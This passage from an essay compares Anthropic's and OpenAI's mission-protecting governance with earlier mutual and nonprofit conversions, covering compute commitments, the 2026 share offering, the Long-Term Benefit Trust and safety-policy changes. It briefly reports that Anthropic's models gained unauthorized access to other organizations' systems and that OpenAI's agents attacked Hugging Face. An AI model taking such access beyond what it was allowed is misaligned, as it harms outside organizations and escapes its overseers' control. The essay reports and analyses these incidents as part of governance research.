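He doubts that the trust is the right body for the job, because its members seem to him to have been chosen for good governance rather than AI safety. Lichtenberg's descriptions of the four trustees support this. Neil Shah runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Some of that experience is relevant to dangerous technology, but none of them made a career in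 AI safety. They can hire experts or appoint them as directors, and have years to do so, because all seven founders are still in the group.

### The bill for computing

Anthropic went public although it was not running out of money. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion in total and still held $131 billion. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. Its accounts also include a loss of about $80 billion from notes that investors could exchange for shares. The notes rose in value with the shares, and accounting rules treat that rise as a loss for the company although no cash leaves it.

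Anthropic needs capital to pay for computing it has already committed to buy. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases on computing and infrastructure. In October, Mowshowitz estimated the company's total computing commitments at about $800 billion. In November, Zinner used the final prospectus to estimate its total commitments of all kinds at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

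At the first half's rate, Anthropic's cash flow would be $7.8 billion a year, which would take 53 years to pay off the leases and 115 years to pay off the full $900 billion. This comparison makes Anthropic's position look worse than it is, because cash flow is what remains after the company has paid for the computing it already uses. It is also out of date, since Anthropic reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier, and Mowshowitz calculates that revenue grew by about 45% in those three months.

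A fairer comparison is between revenue and the payments due soonest. Zinner reports that Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of its commitments in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. The table shows what share of its revenue over those months this would take at different growth rates, starting from $17.0 billion a quarter.

| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue over the twelve months | Commitments as a share of revenue |
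|---|---|---|
| None | $68 billion | 104% |
| 10% | $87 billion | 81% |
| 20% | $110 billion | 65% |
| 45% | $187 billion | 38% |

Salaries and other costs have to come out of the rest. If growth stopped, Anthropic could not pay these bills from sales. If it grew 10% a quarter, it would probably still fall short, but at 45% it would have plenty left over.

After the first year, whether Anthropic can afford the commitments depends on when the payments fall due. If the $900 billion were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $90 billion a year. If it could spend half of its revenue on that, it would need revenue of $180 billion a year, about 2.6 times the third-quarter rate. Revenue would reach that level in less than nine months at 45% growth a quarter, and in a little over two and a half years at 10%. Anthropic can afford the commitments if fast growth lasts a few more years. If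 it doesn't, the company would have much less money to spare, because it would owe most of the $900 billion whether or not customers came.

### The November offering

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic priced 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic 2026). The banks handling the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more, raising the total to $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC) bought $26.0 billion of non-voting Class N shares at the same price, according to Anthropic's closing announcement (Anthropic 2026). Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion of the combined $119.5 billion.

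Capital was a more convincing reason for this sale than for most of the older ones. Prudential raised little for its size, and conversion did not make the British building societies grow faster. Anthropic raised enough for about twenty months of payments at the coming year's rate, and existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of stock, so cashing out was not the main purpose. The listing does let employees and early investors sell later, which they would have wanted anyway. Anthropic already had enough cash to cover nearly two years of those payments, so it could wait to sell, which put it in a much better position to refuse buyers a vote.

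Part of the money came from Google's $10 billion purchase and AMD's $2.5 billion purchase, which counted towards financing that both companies had already agreed to provide under certain conditions. Anthropic got this cash sooner but gave up the same amount of later financing.

Anthropic's suppliers have no general voting rights, but they have other ways to apply pressure. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, before counting the banks' extra shares, and both sell it computing. Zinner describes contracts that specify when Anthropic can draw financing, which deliveries release a payment, and what happens if it misses the rent. He adds that having these rights does not mean any supplier has used them. Like any creditor's rights, they would matter most if revenue fell short.

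### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. The policy tied the development of more powerful models to safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on whether Anthropic can restrain itself, quotes the company's statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more powerful faster than its safeguards improved. One longtime critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the sirens.

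By October 2026, Anthropic was describing restraint to investors differently. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow the development of the most advanced models on its own, because it thinks the whole industry would have to do so together. A company could hold that view and still pause one dangerous model until its safeguards were ready. But the position in the filing depends on what rivals do, whereas the 2023 policy committed Anthropic to act regardless.

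The need for revenue makes a long pause expensive. If a pause cut Anthropic's revenue growth from 45% a quarter to 10%, the company would take in about $100 billion less over the year in the table above, which is more than all its commitments due in that period. A pause would also interrupt the use of AI to improve Anthropic's own AI. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's business plan relies on this work, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

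Legal caution may explain some of the prospectus's wording. Investors can sue a company over misleading statements, so lawyers avoid firm promises about uncertain events. Mowshowitz himself thinks the filing downplays both the danger of AI and how much Anthropic would really give up for safety. The change in the policy is more worrying than the prospectus, because the policy is Anthropic's own and the company can revise it. Like OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team, the policy protects the mission only as long as management wants it to.

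### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic has also refused demands from a powerful customer, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The department accused the company of being unwilling to provide its services for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, Dario Amodei defended the company's record of working with the department but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demands. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

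The department then labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that on 27 August a federal court in northern California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation. The ruling did not settle whether Anthropic's limits on the use of its models were wise.

Anthropic was willing to lose business for a principle, and it could not have known in February how much it would lose. This was a harder test than the Co-operative Bank's lending exclusions, which probably cost it little. Anthropic could afford the refusal, since its third-quarter revenue was still more than twelve times that of a year earlier. The refusal may also have helped it recruit staff and win customers who shared its view. The dispute did not test whether Anthropic would slow the development of new models, which would put the growth of the whole company at risk, rather than just the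 revenue from some uses of a model.

Management made the decision. Anthropic's trust has no part in such choices beyond picking directors, so the episode is better evidence about Amodei and his colleagues than about the strength of the company's governance structure. That structure also did not prevent the kind of accident that OpenAI had, since Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

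### How much depends on the founders

Anthropic defends the arrangement by arguing that somebody has to protect the mission from the stock market, and that the people who wrote the mission are best placed to do it. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report reposted by Ya Libnan, quotes the prospectus as calling the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The trust is meant to provide the independence that founders lack. The founders have also pledged to give away most of their wealth, which makes it less likely that they want control in order to get richer.

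The Public Benefit Fund gives the public a financial stake as well. At $83 a share it was worth about $70 billion, roughly a third of the value of the OpenAI Foundation's holding in September. The fund can pay for good works, but it cannot restrain the company because its shares have no general voting rights.

Critics accept that outside shareholders have little power and ask who will restrain the founders. Popular AI warns that the structure concentrates authority in a small group whose judgments on safety and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks Anthropic's employees whether the leadership would tell them about promises it had dropped, and whether the company bases its decisions on its formal commitments or on what its leaders care about. It also asks them to write down in advance what evidence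 would make them leave.

The post treats leaving as the employees' main way to influence the company. Since the offering they have also been able to vote on certain matters and, on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders need their support to overrule the trust. They know more than any outside shareholder and are closer to the research than the trustees. But many of them own shares, and a long pause would cost them money, so they may be least willing to oppose the founders when restraint would cost the most money.

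## How far the older cases predict what AI companies will do

The last three columns of this table show whether the protection is still in force (rule), whether its guardians still decide (control), and whether the organization still behaves as promised (conduct).

| Case | Source of capital pressure | Protection | Who could enforce it | Rule | Control | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American life insurers that converted fully | Growth and acquisitions | Closed block for old policies | Insurance regulators | Yes | No | Kept for old policies only |
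| British building societies that converted | Growth and acquisitions, with little shortage | Five-year limit on large shareholdings | Regulators | No | No | No |
| Italian popolari | Supervisors' demand for fast access to capital | One vote per member | Members, through the courts | No | No | Not measured |
| Co-operative Bank | Loan losses | Values clause in the articles | Co-operative Group until 2017, then no outsider | Yes | No | Mostly |
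| American public hospitals under private operators | Operating losses | Varied | Varied | Varied | No | No |
| Caritas Christi, sold to Steward | Debt, pensions and old buildings | Promises, mostly for three to five years | Attorney general | Mostly expired | No | Until the main promises lapsed |
| Mission Health, sold to HCA | Unclear | Ten-year service promises | Dogwood foundation, then attorney general | Yes | No | In dispute |
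| Blue Cross of California | Unclear | Value had to stay in charity | State officials | Yes | No | Not measured |
| CareFirst | Unclear | State approval of any sale | Insurance commissioner | Yes | Yes | Not measured |
| Crédit Agricole | Growth and acquisitions | Regional banks' majority stake | Regional banks | Yes | Yes | Not measured |
| Nationwide | Capital to absorb losses | Deferred shares with almost no votes | Members | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
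| Novo Nordisk | Growth, mostly paid from profit | Foundation's extra votes | Foundation | Yes | Yes | Rarely tested |
| Ben & Jerry's | Falling share price, then a sale | Independent board | Independent directors, with little right to sue | Yes | No | Too early to judge |
| OpenAI | Computing | Special share and agreements with two states | Foundation and attorneys general | Yes | In doubt | In dispute |
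| Anthropic | Computing | Trust's special share | Trust, and shareholders in limited ways | Yes | Mostly with the founders | Partly |

The rule survived in nine of the thirteen older cases, but its guardians kept control in only four. In three of those four, the guardians could outvote the investors, and the fourth, CareFirst, never sold to investors. Conversions that went wrong attract more research, so the cases are not a random sample, and nine in thirteen does not estimate how likely a rule is to survive. The cases do show that a rule can stay in the documents long after the people it relied on have gone.

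### The prediction in four premises

Someone who expects OpenAI and Anthropic to go the way of Steward or Northern Rock is relying on something like this argument:

1. The company's spending outruns the money it earns.
2. The outside money that fills the gap brings outside control.
3. New controllers change how the organization behaves.
4. Promises meant to prevent this fail when nobody independent can enforce them.

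If all four are true, the companies will keep the wording of their missions but abandon the missions in practice when they become expensive. Caritas Christi fits all four. Most of the other cases fit only two or three, and it matters which of the four are false for AI companies.

### Spending beyond earnings

The capital shortage was real at Caritas Christi and the Co-operative Bank, and doubtful at the big building societies and most of the large American insurers. The evidence of a shortage is stronger for AI companies. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lévesque (2026), *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Mutuals grow by retaining profit, and Anthropic had no profit to retain in that period.

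The loss was under 4% of revenue, though, and Anthropic still held most of the money it had raised. The pressure comes mainly from computing that it has already committed to buy, about $800 billion by Mowshowitz's estimate, and it will owe most of that whether or not it keeps gaining customers. The pressure is also partly a choice, because an AI company could stay small, as Gore Mutual did while its rival listed, if it stopped trying to build the most advanced models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic intends to do that, so the first premise holds for both.

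### Money without votes

Anthropic's share offering in November is the best evidence against the idea that outside money brings outside control. It initially raised a record $81.3 billion from the public, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, 17% above the offer price, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows. Investors paid this much for shares that can never outvote the founders. When Italy abolished one member, one vote at its big cooperative banks, the chance to buy influence was worth about 12% to shareholders. Anthropic's buyers may also have wanted a discount for weak votes, but nobody can observe what shares with full votes would have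 fetched.

Control did move, but to the founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can count on only three of the board's seven seats, and it needs approval to fill the seventh, which would give it a majority. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), that approval comes from the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The founders could therefore block the trust's majority.

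Before the offering, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The votes insulate them from both those shareholders and the trust.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have a theory of "amoral drift", the process by which companies lose their social goals even when most of their owners share them. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, they argue that companies should not pursue only profit and leave social harm to the government, because regulation cannot reach every harm and some harms are cheaper to avoid than to repair. Not burning coal, for example, is more efficient than cleaning the air afterwards. Shareholders who care about pollution may therefore prefer a cleaner company with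 lower profits.

Competition for control can override that preference. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and a bidder offers $110, planning to raise profits by polluting. One shareholder owns a single share and would give up $1,000 to prevent the pollution if the decision were hers alone. With a million shareholders, her share will almost certainly not decide the outcome. If the chance that it does is below 1%, the $10 gain is worth more to her than that chance of preventing the harm, so she sells. The others reason the same way, and the bid succeeds although each of them would have refused it alone. A board that wants to keep its job expects such a bid and pollutes first. Boards also tend to believe that the law requires them to maximize the share price, so drift can happen without any bidder.

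Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that even directors who distrusted Musk would have breached their legal duties by refusing so high an offer. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could have weighed factors other than price.

The theory fits the older conversions less well. A shareholder collects a bidder's premium only by selling, whereas building society members received their windfall however they had voted. The members of Bradford & Bingley who voted to convert were therefore not trapped in the same way, and apparently wanted the money.

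Hart and Zingales suggest that founders protect a company with charter clauses, shares with unequal votes, or a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic have used versions of all three, and nobody can take over either company against its guardians' wishes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the two companies guarded against the wrong people, because the danger comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold a stake in future profits and also provide something the company cannot do without.

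A young company short of cash pays its engineers and its cloud provider partly in shares. An engineer on a plain salary wants a stable employer, since she gains little if a gamble succeeds and may lose her job if it fails. Shares let her gain a lot from success, which makes the gamble attractive. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, she can also damage the company by leaving.

In the chapter's account of OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, investors began to back out of deals to buy employees' shares after the directors dismissed Sam Altman, and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. Microsoft promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Although the directors answered to no shareholders and had no duty to make a profit, they lost the dispute within days. By February 2024, a completed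 sale of employees' shares valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

### Replies to the drift argument

The chapter says it can only speculate about why OpenAI's staff revolted. Employees may have threatened to leave to protect their shares, out of loyalty to Altman, or because they thought the board had handled his dismissal badly. To tell these motives apart, it would help to know whether employees with large holdings signed sooner than new ones with hardly any.

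Foundation-owned companies are harder for the theory to explain, because some have resisted outside pressure for decades. The chapter acknowledges that they do well when the foundation's directors are separate from the managers and think of themselves as owners. It argues that Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to think that way, because they serve one-year terms and two had already left. But the trustees can renew their terms without limit, so the length of the term may matter less than who is appointed.

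Rewriting a promise can also improve it. *The trust*, an anonymous online essay and a weak source, describes how Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026. The old version had an absolute condition for stopping development. Under the new one, Anthropic would stop only if it were leading the race and also faced a material risk of catastrophe. According to the essay, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, explained internally that the strict promise had pushed teams to play down how capable the models were. If so, the old rule was making the measurements it depended on less reliable.

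The new rule's obvious weakness is that a company never has to stop if it is behind or believes it is. If every developer adopted the rule, at most one would be bound by it. Karnofsky's explanation is compatible with amoral drift, since managers would also like to be rid of a promise that becomes so hard to keep that it distorts the evidence.

Other critics question the proposed remedy more than the problem it addresses. Hart and Zingales want companies to follow their shareholders' social preferences as well as their financial ones. *Socially minded investors and corporate behavior* (2026) objects that informing and mobilizing shareholders to vote takes effort that would achieve more in ordinary politics. Managers would also need more freedom to carry out shareholders' wishes, and could use it to benefit themselves. The paper favors changes to securities and pension law, including mandatory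 disclosure of a firm's social impact. This debate has no practical effect at Anthropic for now, because outside shareholders cannot win a general vote.

### Conduct that changed before control did

In the older cases, new owners often changed an organization's conduct. Converted building societies charged borrowers more, and private operators of public hospitals admitted fewer poor patients. But nonprofit operators also admitted fewer poor patients, and the hedge funds that owned the Co-operative Bank kept its lending exclusions. Investor control was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for conduct to change. The cost of keeping a promise seems to have been a better guide to whether conduct would change.

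The AI companies changed their conduct before investors gained any control. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received its promised computing power, even while the nonprofit had full legal control. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* notes that OpenAI later removed from its mission statement a commitment to being "unconstrained" by a need to make money for investors. It also cites a report that OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team. If the dates in the essay on Anthropic's policy are right, Anthropic changed its stopping rule seven weeks before the trust's appointees first became a majority of the board and nine months before it sold shares to the public.

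The third premise is therefore too narrow. The need to pay for computing puts pressure on whoever is in charge, including founders and nonprofit directors who believe in the mission. This strengthens the prediction in one respect, because a special share that keeps investors out does not relieve that pressure.

Lévesque reaches a similar conclusion by comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with Google DeepMind, the nearest thing to a comparison group because it is part of an ordinary corporation. All three say they want to benefit humanity, but Lévesque finds that they "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" when mission and money conflict. Three companies are too few to show whether legal structure makes no difference or competition among them removes the difference. Competition could have that effect, since nonprofit hospitals copied their for-profit neighbors.

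### Who could make them keep their word

Three of the cases support the fourth premise. Caritas Christi's main promises expired, Quincy's had no penalty attached, and the Ben & Jerry's directors mostly had no right to sue on the company's behalf. The Co-operative Bank's values clause is an exception because it survived even though no outsider could enforce it, but it cost the owners little. North Carolina's attorney general sued to enforce HCA's promises, but more than two years later the case still had no trial date.

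Anthropic's legal advisers say its trust agreement lets the company and groups of long-standing shareholders sue the trustees. That leaves a gap. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but would hardly sue trustees who allowed something unsafe and profitable. Delaware law also protects a PBC's directors when they balance the interests of the public and the shareholders. Courts do not second-guess their decision, whichever side it favors, if they made it with care and without a conflict of interest.

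Lévesque says in the announcement of the AI Now report *Coming Soon* (2026) that listing on the stock market will weaken the incentive to put mission above profit. It will also open new means of enforcement through shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies, according to Lévesque.

Under securities law, investors can sue more easily over what a company says than over what it does. If Anthropic told investors it had tested a model when it had not, and the share price fell when the truth came out, investors could sue. They would have no such claim if Anthropic had warned them that it might release models before finishing the tests. The easiest way for a company to avoid such suits is to promise less, so the threat of them may make its commitments vaguer. Activists at Anthropic can also question management in public, but they cannot outvote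 the founders.

Gadinis is more hopeful. He expects a listed company to face many more questions, and to answer them partly because it wants investors' confidence. He has more doubts about the trust, which would have to make the effort to remove directors if it disagreed with them, and might not be able to remove a majority.

*Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in January 2026, argued that combining profit incentives with nonprofit oversight is structurally incoherent, and treated Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI as a critical test. A jury ruled against Musk that May, according to Gioino. The verdict left OpenAI's structure in place but did not show that it works.

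The Harvard Law Review chapter considers financial devices that need less litigation, such as paying staff in shares whose number depends on the company's safety record over three years. But somebody has to measure that record, and some dangers may take much longer than three years to appear. According to the chapter, an outside body like Anthropic's trust would be the most reliable judge.

A company could also borrow from lenders who share its goals, on terms that penalize it for abandoning them. Suppose it borrows $10 billion at 3% when it would normally pay 5%. It saves $200 million a year, but if it abandons the mission, the debt turns into shares and every existing owner's stake shrinks. Employees and suppliers who own shares would then lose money by pushing for the change. This penalty is roughly the fixed payment that the Quincy hospital contract lacked. The main obstacle is finding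 enough lenders who will accept less interest for the sake of a mission. For comparison, one offering by Anthropic raised at least $81.3 billion from investors who expected a full return.

### How the AI companies differ from the older cases

Investors' willingness to accept weak voting rights counts against the prediction, at least while growth lasts. That willingness may not extend far beyond the leading companies. Idris found in *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure* that only 4 of 96 American AI startups had built social interests into their structure, and the startups founded by OpenAI's former leaders Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not adopt mission guardians. Investors who accept weak voting rights at $83 a share may demand stronger ones if the company has to sell more shares in a bad year.

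A building society member received one payment and had no further say, but an AI researcher holds a stake that grows with the company and has skills the company cannot easily replace. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite* (Dina, 2026). Selling might make them a little more independent, since employees who already have enough money can more easily object or leave.

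Competition also supports the prediction. A cautious building society did not lose its customers within a few months, and the remaining societies roughly kept their market share for twenty years. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it falls behind in using AI to improve AI. In an interview with Ortutay, Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asked whether American companies would rethink their guardrails as they faced open Chinese models that will probably answer anything. Customers with a lot to lose from an unreliable model may push companies toward caution, but they care more about their own losses than about risks to the public.

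Governments have sometimes protected organizations' missions and sometimes undermined them. Maryland saved a nonprofit insurer, and California and Delaware made OpenAI keep its nonprofit in charge. Italy's government abolished the members' voting rule, and the Department of War punished Anthropic for keeping limits on the use of its models. I would not count on the state to protect an AI company's mission without asking what the government in power wants from the technology.

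Probably the most important difference between the AI companies and the older cases is that a lapse in safety is harder to see than a higher mortgage rate or a closed ward. Heffernan could compare building societies' interest rates month by month, and hospital researchers had millions of Medicare records. The AI companies publish nothing comparable. A weakened test may have no visible effect for years, and OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A promise is easier to break when outsiders cannot check it, so this difference supports the prediction but also makes it harder to test. Other listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller and offer little guidance.

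### Signs to watch

Some events over the next few years would be informative because the companies could not easily hide them.

- Changes to the special shares. OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before its Foundation agrees to weaken its own share. Jesse Fried told Gioino that it would not surprise him if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement should its structure make a share offering difficult. Such a request would support the prediction strongly. Turning down money that came with such a condition would count against it.
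- Sales of the Foundation's stake. These are ambiguous by themselves, because a Foundation with fewer shares has less to lose from delaying a model. They would be a bad sign if the Foundation also gave up its right to choose directors, or if the proceeds went to causes unrelated to safety while its oversight staff stayed at zero.
- Safety thresholds rewritten shortly before a launch. The useful comparison is between the new rule and the model released under it. If the model would have failed the old test, the reason given for the change deserves little weight. A threshold that a company tightened at some cost to itself would be evidence the other way.
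- Directors overruling management. Zico Kolter testified that his committee had formally delayed two releases at OpenAI, but the public does not know how long the delays lasted or what they cost. A long, expensive delay that management accepted, after which the directors kept their seats, would be the best single piece of evidence against the prediction.
- The seventh seat on Anthropic's board. A long vacancy, or a refusal by the nominating committee to accept the trust's candidate, would show that the trust's majority exists only on paper.
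- Disagreement in print. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year, assesses its progress towards five goals and ends with a commentary from the trust. Trustees who never criticize anything in several years of such commentaries are either very satisfied or not doing much.
- Spending when growth slows. If revenue falls short and safety teams shrink faster than the rest of the company, the money will have decided. Neither company has yet been through a bad year with its present structure.

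A year or two without trouble at an AI company would prove little. Steward sold its hospital buildings six years after it bought them, and Northern Rock had been a bank for almost ten years when its depositors began queuing to withdraw their money.
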